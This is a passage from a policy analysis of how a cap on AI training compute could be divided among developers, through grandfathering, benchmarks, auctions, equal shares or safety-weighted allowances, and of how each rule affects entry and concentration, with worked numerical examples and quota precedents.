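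With a rolling baseline, the regulator recalculates shares every year from recent use. Once the cap applies, no developer can increase its use without buying allowances, but it can lose part of its share by leaving allowances unused. Suppose D has 8 of the 80 units and needs only 6. If it leaves 2 unused while the others use everything, next year it gets 80 × 6/78 = 6.2 units. D therefore has a reason to run 2 units of pointless training to protect its share. A developer that paused for safety reasons would also lose part of its future allowance.

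A rolling baseline would also make this year's allowances expensive to buy. If E buys 8 units from A and uses them, E's baseline rises by 8 and A's falls by 8, so next year E gets 8 more units for free and A gets 8 fewer. A would want payment for those later losses as well as for the units it sells now. Averaging the baseline over several years would slow these changes but not prevent them.

### Output benchmarks

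A regulator can base each company's share on what it produces instead of what it consumes. In carbon markets, for instance, a steelmaker may receive a fixed number of free allowances per tonne of steel. A steelmaker that emits less per tonne than this benchmark can sell its spare allowances, and one that emits more has to buy some.

The hard part of benchmarking AI training is choosing which output to measure. Suppose the regulator uses customer numbers, and A, B, C, D and E have 300, 300, 200, 150 and 50 million customers. A benchmark of 0.1 units per million customers gives them 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 units, for a total of 100. To stay within the cap of 80, the regulator multiplies each figure by 0.8. Compared with grandfathering, A loses 8 units because it trains more per customer than the others, while D and E gain 4 each.

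Companies would then try to inflate their customer numbers. One million more customers would bring D about 0.068 units, worth 6.8 million dollars a year, so D could afford to pay people almost 7 dollars each to open an account. Counting revenue instead would prevent this, but two companies could inflate their revenue by buying services from each other. Neither measure would help a laboratory that trained models for research and had no customers.

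Bornstein and Bedi propose a benchmark for their cap, which covers inference but not training. A company's allowance is:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured by the operations it uses. B is a benchmark for how much power an operation should need. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can lower for past violations or monopolistic behaviour and raise to stop a company from moving abroad. The allowances are in units of power, so a company that needs 20 per cent less power per operation than the benchmark can sell a fifth of its allowances or perform 25 per cent more operations.

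This does not fix a total, because a company that performs more operations receives more allowances, whatever other companies do. To keep to a fixed total, the regulator would have to scale everyone's allowances down, as in the customer example. Lowering one company's assistance factor would then shift allowances to its competitors. If A's factor falls to 0.5, its allowance drops from 24 units to 14.1, and the other four share the 9.9 units it loses, which would give them an incentive to accuse A of violations.

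The paper also offers a proof that cap-and-trade reduces the number of operations. It assumes that a company using x operations loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance and pays a cost of a for each operation. Without a cap, the company does best by using:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under cap-and-trade, the company can buy or sell allowances at a price of b per operation. Every operation now costs it a + b, either because it must buy an allowance or because it gives up the chance to sell one. Its best choice becomes:

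x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. For example, use falls from 1 to 0.5 when k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3. The algebra is correct, but the result assumes that the price and the company's allowance are given. The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula for x, so a company with 5 allowances uses 0.5 and tries to sell 4.5. If every company had 5, nobody would buy, the price would fall to zero and use would return to 1.

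Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company with a large enough allowance can be better off under their system than without it. In the same example, the allowance must be more than two thirds of the company's original use. But the company profits by selling allowances to other companies, so if identical companies all received the same allowance, none could profit in this way.

A more serious problem is that the proof does not use the allocation formula, under which a company earns allowances by performing operations. Suppose each operation earns the company one allowance. An extra operation then earns back the allowance it uses up, so the company goes back to using 1, as it would without a cap. A company efficient enough to earn 1.25 allowances per operation would make money on each one and use 2. Basing allowances on earlier years' output, as the European carbon market does, would delay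 this effect and weaken it somewhat. The proof therefore supports putting a price on operations, but not the paper's way of handing out allowances.

The same formula would work even worse for training. If output meant training operations, the more a company trained, the more it would be allowed to train, and the benchmark would become a rolling baseline.

### Auctions

An auction makes developers pay the government for allowances. Suppose the five developers make these bids:

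| Developer | Units wanted most | Bid per unit | Further units wanted | Bid per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $150 million | 10 | $90 million |
| B | 20 | $130 million | 10 | $80 million |
| C | 10 | $120 million | 10 | $70 million |
| D | 10 | $110 million | 0 | |
| E | 10 | $100 million | 0 | |

The government accepts the highest bids until it has sold all 80 units, and every winner pays the lowest accepted bid, 100 million dollars per unit. A pays 3 billion dollars, B pays 2 billion, and C, D and E pay 1 billion each, so the government receives 8 billion. If the government had instead given the allowances away by grandfathering and the companies had traded them at the same price, E would still have paid 1 billion dollars for its 10 units, but the money would have gone to its competitors.

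An auction needs no baseline, so nobody gains by training more beforehand. However, a large bidder can lower the price by asking for fewer units. If A asks for only 29 units, B buys the remaining unit for 80 million dollars, and the price falls to 80 million for everyone. A loses a unit on which it would have gained 50 million dollars, but it saves 20 million on each of the other 29, so it is 530 million dollars better off. The government loses 1.6 billion. A minimum price would limit the loss if the regulator could guess the right level.

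A could also keep E out by raising its bid for the further 10 units from 90 to 101 million dollars. A would then pay 11 million more for each of those units than the unit is worth to it, and 1 million more for each of its other 30. The total cost is 140 million dollars a year, which A might be willing to pay to avoid a new competitor. A limit of 30 units per bidder would prevent this, as long as A could not bid through another company.

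Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions because they expect companies to move abroad to avoid paying, a problem they call "AI leakage". This concern is reasonable for a cap in one country, but weaker if countries that control the chip supply join. Free allowances also do little to keep a company at home if it can get more compute elsewhere, unless it loses its future allowances by leaving.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a permit auction in its "Plan A", a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries cap their total production of robots and computing hardware and sell permits to the highest bidders, who can trade them freely. The permits cover building the hardware, so they would not limit the share used for training. Rodriguez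 and Cox say in a podcast summary that the cap lets capacity double once a year, during a period of extremely fast economic growth.

The money from the permits would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". In the five-developer example, 8 billion dollars would give each of about 340 million Americans only 24 dollars a year, but Plan A assumes a far larger economy, in which only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the scheme to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and says companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they have to pay before they build anything. The public would share only the proceeds, and a small group would still own the hardware.

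### Equal shares

Under equal shares, each of n developers gets K/n, so the five get 16 units each. D receives 6 units more than it used last year and could sell them for 600 million dollars, while A loses more than half of its compute. Because past use does not affect the shares, developers have no incentive to inflate it.

The number of companies matters instead. If A splits into four, there are eight companies with 10 units each, and A's four together hold its original 40. The regulator would therefore have to treat companies with the same owner as one, and decide when an investment or a close partnership amounts to ownership. It would also need a test for who counts as a developer, because otherwise people would set up companies just to collect allowances and sell them.

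Equal shares can also be too small for a large training run. The 150-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would take 39 units, so any developer repeating it would have to buy more than half of the allowances it needed from others. With ten developers, each would get 8 units.

Bornstein and Bedi think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a newer and smaller company such as Harvey AI. OpenAI would probably have to limit how many people it served. This argument applies better to their cap on inference than to a cap on training, because a company can keep serving its customers with an old model without training a new one.

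US officials considered a related rule for chip exports in March 2026. According to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, each Chinese company could have bought up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips, with similar AMD chips counting towards the limit, and total shipments could have reached a million. Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they wanted more than twice the limit. Most applications came from a few such large companies, which together could have received at most hundreds of thousands of chips under the limit.

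It would have taken at least 14 customers to buy the full million. Every customer had the same ceiling, so anything the largest companies could not buy would have gone to smaller buyers or stayed unsold. Under equal shares with trading, the smaller buyers could have sold their unused rights to Alibaba or ByteDance.

### Allowances for a good safety record

A regulator could give more allowances to developers with better safety records. One way is to multiply each baseline b by a safety score s before dividing the cap:

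allowance = K × b × s / (sum of b × s for all developers)

Suppose A has a serious incident and scores 0.5, while B, C and D score 1. Their weighted baselines are 20, 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 80, so these are also their allowances. A gets 12 fewer units than it would under ordinary grandfathering, and the other three can train as much as they did last year. Christoph's risk multiplier instead changes how many permits a run needs and leaves the number a company receives unchanged.

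The loss would cost A 1.2 billion dollars a year, which gives it a strong incentive to prevent incidents but also to hide them. Regulators might learn less about accidents than if reporting carried no penalty. Punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself would partly address this.

A fixed total also gives developers a reason not to help each other with safety, because every unit A loses goes to its competitors. If B finds a way to fix A's safety problem and shares it, A's score returns to 1 and B's own allowance falls from 30 units to 24, which costs B 600 million dollars a year. The regulator can avoid this by cancelling the units that A loses, so that B loses nothing by helping A. A would then get half of its normal 32 units, the others would keep their normal 24, 16 and 8, and total training would fall to 64 units.

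E has no record to score. It gets nothing under this formula anyway, because it has no baseline, but the regulator would still have to decide how to score companies without a record if it used scores to divide a reserve for entrants. Giving newcomers a perfect score would reward companies for closing after an incident and reopening under a new name, while a low score would keep out careful newcomers along with careless ones.

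### Google's internal market for training chips

Google already uses a market to divide a limited supply of training compute, though only among its own business units. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which allocates several hundred thousand chips. Traditionally, planners assigned chips every three or six months, and engineers had to negotiate with them whenever a team needed more before the next assignment.

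In the Quota Marketplace, senior administrators give each business unit a "market weight", which sets its total purchasing power. Each unit then pays its teams an income in credits. A unit can issue as many credits as it likes, but issuing more only makes each one worth less. Software bids for the teams, and the system sets a price for each type of chip about once a minute. Each team gets the chips it wants, up to the number its bid can buy at that price.

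Suppose there are 80 chips and three teams bid 60, 40 and 20 credits, each wanting more chips than its bid will buy. The price is 120/80 = 1.5 credits per chip, and the teams get 40, 26.7 and 13.3 chips. When demand or supply changes, the division adjusts without renegotiation. If the first team then needs only 20 chips, the price falls to 1 and the others get 40 and 20. If Google instead takes 20 chips away for another purpose, the price rises to 2 and the teams get 30, 20 and 10.

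Some business units also owned chips before the market existed and can use those first. If a unit has 30 such chips and buys 10 more at 2 credits each, it charges its teams an average of only 0.5 credits per chip. Like grandfathered allowances, the older chips give their owners a lasting advantage.

Sivan and colleagues compare the use of one popular chip type in a market pool and a traditional pool of similar size, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. On average, 93 per cent of chips of this type were busy in the market pool, compared with 75 per cent in the traditional one. Low-priority work that filled spare capacity took up 5.67 per cent of them in the market pool and 33.5 per cent in the traditional one. Work given priority therefore occupied about 87 per cent in the market pool and 42 per cent in the traditional one.

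The market also used chips that would otherwise have sat idle until needed, such as spare capacity for surges in customer demand. Over ten weeks these added at least 25 per cent to its supply. When a new type of chip arrived, its price started very low, and teams adapted their software to use it without being told to.

These results were measured on a large working system, but they come from Google, which built it and did not assign teams to the two pools at random. The market suits work that can tolerate interruptions, which is easier to fit around other jobs. It also interrupts jobs somewhat more often than the old system did. In about 10 per cent of cases, a team had enough quota overall but still faced competition for chips at a particular location.

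Sivan and colleagues also explain why it helps to let teams choose when to spend their credits. Suppose two teams share two chips over two days, and one has urgent work on the first day and the other on the second. If they split the chips equally each day, each team gets one chip when it urgently needs two. In a market, each can save its credits for its urgent day and get both chips. Tradable allowances could give developers the same flexibility within a year.

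They prove that their market leaves no way to make one team better off without making another worse off. The proof assumes that teams can predict their needs and future prices, and that no team is large enough to affect prices. The last assumption may be roughly right at Google, with thousands of users a day. It would be wrong for five developers, because A could lower the auction price by a fifth if it gave up a single unit.

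An administrator can give one team more credits without taking any from another, which is a claimed advantage of credits. But the number of chips is fixed, so the other teams can end up with fewer chips. If the third team in the example, which bid 20 credits, receives 40 more and bids all 60, the price rises from 1.5 to 2 credits per chip and the team gets 30 chips instead of 13.3. The other two teams lose a total of 16.7 chips, although they have as many credits as before.

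Google can tolerate this because its teams have a common employer. Senior managers settle disputes about whose work matters most, and company policy forbids teams from deliberately disrupting one another. A team that loses chips still benefits, at least indirectly, if another team's project succeeds. Rival developers have no such common interest, and no manager whose judgement they all accept. Before they could bid, a regulator would have to set their market weights, and setting them in proportion to last year's use would be a form of grandfathering.

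Rivals would also have more reason to use the tricks that Sivan and colleagues warn about. For example, a team can submit a job that needs every chip at one location and is therefore unlikely to run. The bid raises the price for everyone else, but the team pays nothing if the job doesn't run, because the system charges only for chips used. Charging teams for all the chips they win would stop this, but would also charge teams whose jobs failed to start through no fault of their own. Another option is to charge for the value of the work each job displaces, but the price of the same chips would then vary by job, which users would find harder to understand.

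## How allocation affects entry and concentration among AI developers

Montgomery (1972) proved in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* that if companies trade allowances freely and none of them can influence the price, the initial allocation affects who gets richer but not who ends up using the allowances. The choice of allocation rule would then matter much less. Hahn and Stavins (2010) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*.

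The five developers' auction bids show how it works. The uses they value at $100 million a unit or more add up to the cap of 80, and nobody values a further unit at more than $90 million. Trade at $100 million a unit therefore leads to the same result from either starting point:

| Developer | Starts with, under grandfathering | Then | Starts with, under equal shares | Then | Uses in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
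| A | 32 | sells 2 | 16 | buys 14 | 30 |
| B | 24 | sells 4 | 16 | buys 4 | 20 |
| C | 16 | sells 6 | 16 | sells 6 | 10 |
| D | 8 | buys 2 | 16 | sells 6 | 10 |
| E | 0 | buys 10 | 16 | sells 6 | 10 |

E trains with 10 units in both cases, but it pays its competitors $1 billion under grandfathering and receives $600 million from them under equal shares.

This result means a legislature can use allowances to win votes without making the system work worse. Hahn and Stavins give the example of the 1990 US cap on sulphur dioxide, when extra allowances for Ohio power companies secured Senator John Glenn's support. They find that independence holds in some pollution markets but not in others. If independence fails for compute, every allowance a government gives away to gain support also changes who can train models.

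### Costs, credit and habit

To trade quotas, companies have to find a partner, agree on a price and pay lawyers or brokers. According to Hahn and Stavins, a constant transaction cost per unit reduces trade without making the final allocation depend on the initial one, but this may not hold when companies choose between a few large options instead of adjusting smoothly. Developers planning training runs often face that kind of choice.

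Suppose trading each unit costs $25 million in fees. Under grandfathering, only C's 6 spare units, which it values at $70 million each, are still worth trading. D buys 2 of them and E gets 4 instead of 10. Under equal shares, the gains from trade are large enough that all the earlier trades still go ahead, and E still ends up with 10 units.

Bargaining also puts a newcomer at a disadvantage by revealing its plans. When E asks for 10 units, its competitors learn roughly how large a model it is planning. An anonymous exchange would help, but with only five traders, competitors could probably still guess who was buying.

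Raising the money is a separate problem for E. At $2 an hour for an H100, renting the chips for 10 units would cost E about $180 million. If E also has to buy the allowances, it needs another $1 billion before it has a model to sell. In principle, A bears the same cost for each allowance it uses, since it could have sold that allowance instead, but it doesn't have to raise the cash and can even borrow against its free allowances. Hahn and Stavins conclude that when credit is limited, the initial allocation can affect which companies enter a market and which leave.

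Companies may also keep the allowances they receive. Managers may find it easier to plan around their own allocation, or may want a higher price for an allowance they hold than they would pay to buy one. If A, B and C all kept their allowances, E would have none to buy.

Uncertainty widens the difference when trade is limited and companies dislike risk. Companies with few allowances then spend too much on reducing their need for them, while those with many spend too little. A newcomer in E's position might work unusually hard on efficient algorithms, which would weaken the cap.

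### Companies large enough to move the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) examines what happens when one company is large enough to influence the price of allowances. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes the model, which has one large company and many small ones that take the price as given.

In terms of compute, let A start with a allowances, use u of them and sell the rest, a − u. (A negative number means that A buys.) The value of A's training is V(u), and the price is p(u), which rises as A keeps more and leaves less for the others. A chooses u to maximise:

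V(u) + p(u) × (a − u)

At its best choice, the value of its last unit is:

V′(u) = p(u) − p′(u) × (a − u)

In a competitive market, A would keep training until its last unit was worth exactly the allowance price. The second term on the right moves A away from that point unless A neither buys nor sells. The market therefore reaches the competitive outcome only if A starts with the number of allowances it would have used under perfect competition. If A starts with more, it sells too few in order to keep the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price low.

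For a numerical version, replace the blocks of bids with straight lines and treat B, C, D and E as a group of small companies. Let A's next unit be worth 160 − 2u million dollars, and let the group's be worth 200 − 2v, where v is the number of units it uses. Because v = 80 − u, the price is 40 + 2u. With perfect competition, A uses 30 units at a price of $100 million, as in the auction. With market power:

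u = 20 + a/3

A then makes only two thirds of the trades it should. With 60 allowances, it would sell 20 instead of 30, and the price would rise to $120 million. With the 32 it gets under grandfathering, it would sell 1.3 instead of 2, which makes little difference. Under equal shares, it would buy 9.3 instead of 14, so the smaller companies would keep more compute but earn less from selling allowances.

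Grandfathering does well here because A's past use is close to what it needs now. Past use is a poor guide to current needs in an industry that changes quickly, and it can't be used to estimate the needs of E, which needs 10 units and starts with none. A fully informed regulator could give each company the amount it would end up with, but Montero observes that regulators rarely have full information. Later models with several large companies lead to the same condition, except that every large company has to start with the right amount.

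### Keeping allowances from a rival

The large company in Hahn's model cares only about the price of allowances and the value of using them itself. In 1989 Misiolek and Elder pointed out that such a company may also compete in another market with the companies that buy allowances. It then has a reason to sell fewer allowances, or buy more, to raise its rivals' costs.

If every unit A keeps from the others earns it an extra $30 million in profit from its AI products, its best choice becomes u = 25 + a/3.

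| A starts with | Competitive market | A influences the price | A also profits from excluding rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (equal shares) | Buys 14 at $100 million | Buys 9.3 at $91 million | Buys 14.3 at $101 million |
| 32 (grandfathering) | Sells 2 at $100 million | Sells 1.3 at $101 million | Buys 3.7 at $111 million |
| 60 | Sells 30 at $100 million | Sells 20 at $120 million | Sells 15 at $130 million |

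Under equal shares, A's two motives nearly cancel, because it wants to buy less to hold the price down and more to keep allowances from its rivals. Under grandfathering, the motives work in the same direction, so A buys allowances when it should be selling them. Hahn and Stavins describe the same pattern more generally. A dominant company that starts with no allowances may end up holding closer to the efficient number if it wants to exclude rivals, while one that starts with a very large share moves further from it.

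Montero doubts that the motive to exclude changes trading much. In his model, a polluter with power over its product's price also produces less, which leaves it with spare permits to sell. In his numerical example, this effect cancels the motive to exclude, so the large company trades as many permits as it would under perfect competition, although it raises the prices of both permits and its product. He concludes that if a large company bought permits, that would not prove it was excluding anyone. The offsetting effect would probably be weaker for AI, because a developer that served fewer customers would free some chips but no training allowances.

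Exclusion is also harder to arrange when there are several possible sellers. If C sells its 6 spare units to E for $100 million each, it gains $180 million compared with using them itself. C will refuse only if competition from E would cost it more than that. It has no reason to consider A's and B's losses from E's entry unless they compensate it. All the incumbents may therefore want E kept out, while each would prefer that another company turn down the sale. With hundreds of sellers, a newcomer would almost certainly find one willing to sell, but four companies that deal with each other every year could learn to refuse such sales without making an agreement.

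### Many developers or large runs

The initial concentration of allowances matters less if trade works well. If it works badly, companies will mostly train with the allowances they first receive. The table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of the initial allocation under each rule, and which developers could do a frontier run without trading, assuming such a run needs 20 units.

| Rule | HHI of allowances | Developers with 20 units or more |
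|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 3,000 | A, B |
| Safety record | 2,810 | A, B, C |
| Grandfathering with 10% reserve | 2,530 | A, B |
| Auction | 2,500 | A, B |
| Output benchmark | 2,450 | A, B |
| Equal shares | 2,000 | None |

Equal shares give the lowest concentration but leave no developer able to train a frontier model. Allocating by safety record gives the second-highest concentration but lets the most developers train one. This result is partly luck, because A's penalty happens to leave it with exactly 20 units and gives C just enough. A regulator that judged the rules by HHI alone would miss how many developers each rule allows to train a frontier model.

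Under any allocation rule, if the cap is K and a frontier run needs s units, at most K/s developers can each carry out one in a year. With a cap of 80 units and runs of 20, the maximum is four. Even if four developers shared the whole cap equally, the HHI would be 2,500, and nothing would be left for E or for small experiments. If a frontier run needed 40 units, the maximum would be two developers and the HHI could not fall below 5,000.

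Better algorithms would not make room for more developers if the regulator keeps cutting the cap to offset them. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match today's frontier model to a third. If the regulator also cuts the cap to a third, K/s is still 4. Without a cap, falling compute requirements gradually let more companies reach a given level of capability, so a cap that tightens with algorithmic progress would remove one of the main ways newcomers catch up.

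A per-run ceiling would ease the conflict. With equal shares and a ceiling of 16 units, every developer could carry out the largest legal run, and no company would gain by combining several shares to train one model. But nobody could carry out a larger run, a limit that some supporters of a cap would want anyway.

### Who has the compute today

A real cap would apply to an industry in which a few companies already own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 25 per cent, while Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad.

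Owning chips is different from using them to develop AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Main sources of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | Google |
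| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | SpaceX |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,200. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. They are also a poor guide to training compute alone, since OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. The choice of baseline year would matter a great deal, because OpenAI had only 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, less than a quarter of what it had a year later.

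Epoch AI estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A newcomer with money can therefore look for chips elsewhere, but under a cap on training it would need allowances as well. The cap would also shift some market power from companies that own chips to companies that hold allowances. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West argued that scarce compute strengthened the cloud companies and that giving others access to public compute would not by itself reduce concentration. Under a cap, a public data centre would help E even less unless the government supplied allowances with the chips.

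Several cloud companies are suppliers, competitors and part-owners of the developers that rent from them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent when its shares began trading in November 2026. Neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon's Nova models and Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in, and may learn things about Anthropic that help them compete with it.

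OpenAI's ownership is similar. Microsoft holds 27 per cent, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Amazon has invested $50 billion for roughly 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) regards such investments as hedges in case the companies' own AI work falls behind.

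These links could change how companies trade allowances. Google shares in Anthropic's earnings, so it would have less reason to withhold allowances from Anthropic than from a newcomer in which it has no stake. Amazon would have a similar reason to favour both Anthropic and OpenAI. A newcomer might have to offer a cloud company shares to get allowances as well as chips.

They also make concentration hard to measure. If a regulator counted Google and Anthropic as one holder, the HHI for the five would be about 3,200 instead of 2,200. That would exaggerate Google's control, since its Anthropic shares are non-voting. But counting the two companies separately ignores their financial ties.

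### What would help newcomers, and at what cost

**Entrant reserves.** A reserve of 10 per cent gives E 8 units, which is enough for a small model but not for a frontier run. To give E 20 units, enough for a frontier run, the regulator would have to reserve a quarter of the cap. The incumbents would then get 24, 18, 12 and 6 units, and B could no longer carry out a frontier run with its own allowances. Two developers could still do so, but they would now be A and E. If E had to share the reserve with another newcomer, only A could carry out a frontier run.

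The regulator also has to decide whether newcomers may sell their allowances. If sales are allowed, E, which has a good use for only 10 units, would make $1 billion by selling the other 10. If sales are forbidden, E may use them for training that is worth little to anyone. A newcomer that loses its allowances when it stops training has a further reason to continue. Hahn and Stavins make the same objection to the European carbon market, where new plants received free allowances and plants that closed lost theirs, which acted as a subsidy for production.

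EPA considered weakening the large CFC producers' hold on the market in a different way, by giving production permits to importers as well. Hahn and Stavins report that it decided against this to save administrative and trading costs.

**Holding limits.** A limit on how many allowances one company may hold would stop A from buying up the market. It would work best if the regulator could set it close to the size of a frontier run. With a limit of 20 units, A, B and C would end up with 20 each, and D and E with 10 each. Three developers could then carry out a frontier run instead of two, and the HHI would fall from 2,500 to about 2,190. But 10 units would move from A, which values them at $150 million each, to C, which values them at $70 million each, a loss of $800 million a year. If the limit were 19, no developer could carry out a frontier run.

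A limit on each developer's share of allowances, like a system of equal shares, requires a rule on when one company's stake in another means their allowances are counted together. In the 2025 estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each be slightly above a limit of 25 per cent. If Anthropic's allowances counted as Google's, Google would have 45 per cent.

If allowances expire each year, as EPA's did, a large company cannot stockpile them and release them slowly to keep prices high. Montero gives a numerical example in which companies can use permits over several years, and a large company and a group of small ones have identical costs. If the large company receives all the permits, the initial price is 55 per cent above the competitive level and the efficiency loss is 28 per cent. If the small companies receive them all, the large company can lower the initial price by only about 4 per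 cent, and the efficiency loss is 7 per cent.

The large buyer does worse because it cannot credibly promise to stop buying. The small companies know it will buy more later, so they hold their allowances until the price rises. Expiry is therefore most useful under grandfathering, where the largest developers are likely to be sellers. Under equal shares, the largest developers are buyers, and letting companies save allowances would protect the smaller ones that sell to them.

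Expiry also makes a large run harder for a newcomer. If E could save its 8 reserved units each year, it would have enough for a frontier run after two and a half years. The regulator could let only small holders save allowances, but a frontier run would then use several years' allowances in one year, and total training that year could exceed the cap. Expiry also doesn't fully stop companies from withholding allowances. A could let some lapse, or use them for pointless training, if keeping them from E was worth more to A than selling them.

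The regulator could use **shrinking baselines**, starting with grandfathering and then cutting the free allowances by 10 per cent of their original number each year and auctioning the rest. In the fourth year, A, B, C and D would receive 22.4, 16.8, 11.2 and 5.6 units free, and the government would sell 24. If trade worked perfectly, the auction would change only who received the money. In a market with few sellers, it would also let E buy from the government, which has no reason to keep E out.

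At $100 million per allowance and with a constant cap, the reductions would lower the value of A's free allowances over ten years from $32 billion to $17.6 billion. Incumbents would have a strong reason to lobby to stop the reductions, and the newcomer this would harm might not exist yet.

Under equal shares, two developers could pool their allocations for a total of 32 units, carry out one frontier run and still have 12 units left for other work. Two such pairs would give four developers access to a frontier model. Under grandfathering, C and D could pool their allocations for a total of 24 units and have a frontier model, as A and B would.

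But pooling undoes much of the reduction in concentration. If five companies have equal shares and four of them pool in pairs, counting each pair as one developer gives an HHI of 3,600, higher than under grandfathering. The partners could still compete with different products based on the same model, though they would have to share methods and plans to train it. A competition authority would worry that they might also agree on prices. The model would also be easier to steal, because each additional company with a copy is another place to steal it from.

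### Whether a cap would protect incumbents

Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI policy should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by "concentrating power in a small set of companies". They were writing about measures to slow AI research in general, and were unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. Their warning applies strongly to a grandfathered cap, which in the example gives four incumbents allowances worth $8 billion a year.

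Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, found that large technology companies already had an advantage because they controlled computing, data, existing models and distribution channels. He argued that new companies are more likely than established ones to develop disruptive products, and that the industry will stagnate if they cannot enter easily. If allowances were grandfathered, newcomers would also have to get those from their competitors. A government that wants slower progress may accept losing some innovation, but it could limit training to the same total without giving incumbents this advantage.

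The usual reply is that training costs already keep almost everyone out. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $1 billion that E pays for allowances looks small next to these figures, but that amount is invented, and nobody knows what an allowance would cost under a strict cap.

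The cost of training also limits entry differently from a compute cap, because investors can finance any number of developers, whereas a fixed total of compute allows only a limited number of frontier runs. Anthropic overcame the cost barrier by raising $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and a company with better algorithms may need less. Corrigan notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had released models that rivalled American ones at lower prices. High costs therefore make it likely that few newcomers will enter in the near future, but they are a poor reason to give incumbents a permanent claim on the allowances.

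The motives of companies that support limits are hard to judge. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company worried about safety would say this, since slowing down alone might just let less careful rivals overtake it, but so would a company that wanted to hold back competitors. Which allocation rule a company will accept is a better test, because a developer that wants less training for the sake of safety should be willing to accept an auction, even though it would have to pay for allowances it might otherwise get free.

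Some people may welcome concentration because a regulator can watch a few developers more closely than many, with fewer sites to inspect and fewer staff to interview. Companies with fewer rivals may also feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly. But a regulator that depends on three or four companies for information and expertise may find it hard to punish any of them. Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. More developers would not necessarily prevent this, since he finds that the leading US companies had all focused for years on ever-larger language models.

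Concentration among developers may simplify supervision of the largest models less than expected. An annual cap of 80 units allows at most four 20-unit runs, and inspectors would have to check each one whether one company or four carried them out. Concentration would save inspectors more work on small experiments, which many more companies can afford, but a regulator could reduce that work by exempting small developers instead.

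## What existing quota systems show about entry and concentration

Governments have allocated quotas for refrigerants, air pollution, fish and airport slots based on past activity. None of these systems was designed to test how this affects newcomers, and in most cases something else, such as prices or the total quota, changed at the same time. But real companies competed under these quotas, whereas everything known about dividing a compute cap comes from theory and invented numbers.

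### HCFCs: shares fixed in the 1990s

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many air conditioners and insulating foams. HCFCs harm the ozone layer much less than CFCs, and members of the Montreal Protocol accepted them as a stopgap until 2030. The treaty limited US consumption to 15,240 weighted tonnes a year from 1996. For several years consumption stayed about 15 per cent below that limit without company quotas. It approached the limit in 1998 and 1999, and in January 2003 EPA divided the limit among companies.

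Under EPA's 2003 rule, each company's baseline was its own highest year between 1994 and 1997, because no single year was typical for all companies. EPA set these baselines once. One company asked EPA to reset the shares every two or three years, but EPA thought this would make it hard for companies to plan. Seven of the eight commenters preferred fixed shares, although many of them worried that the shares would stop matching the market.

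EPA shared that worry about part of the market. It set baselines only for the three HCFCs it meant to phase out first. It didn't assign company shares for the less ozone-depleting ones, because demand for them was growing fast and it expected that dividing them by past sales would restrict supply. A regulator dividing training compute would face this problem across the whole industry.

The provision for entrants covered only small businesses that had begun importing after 1997 but before 5 April 1999, the day EPA announced that it was considering allowances. EPA reasoned that such a business might not have known a rule was coming. The provision therefore offered nothing to businesses that might want to enter later. The final allocation included allowances for one "new entrant".

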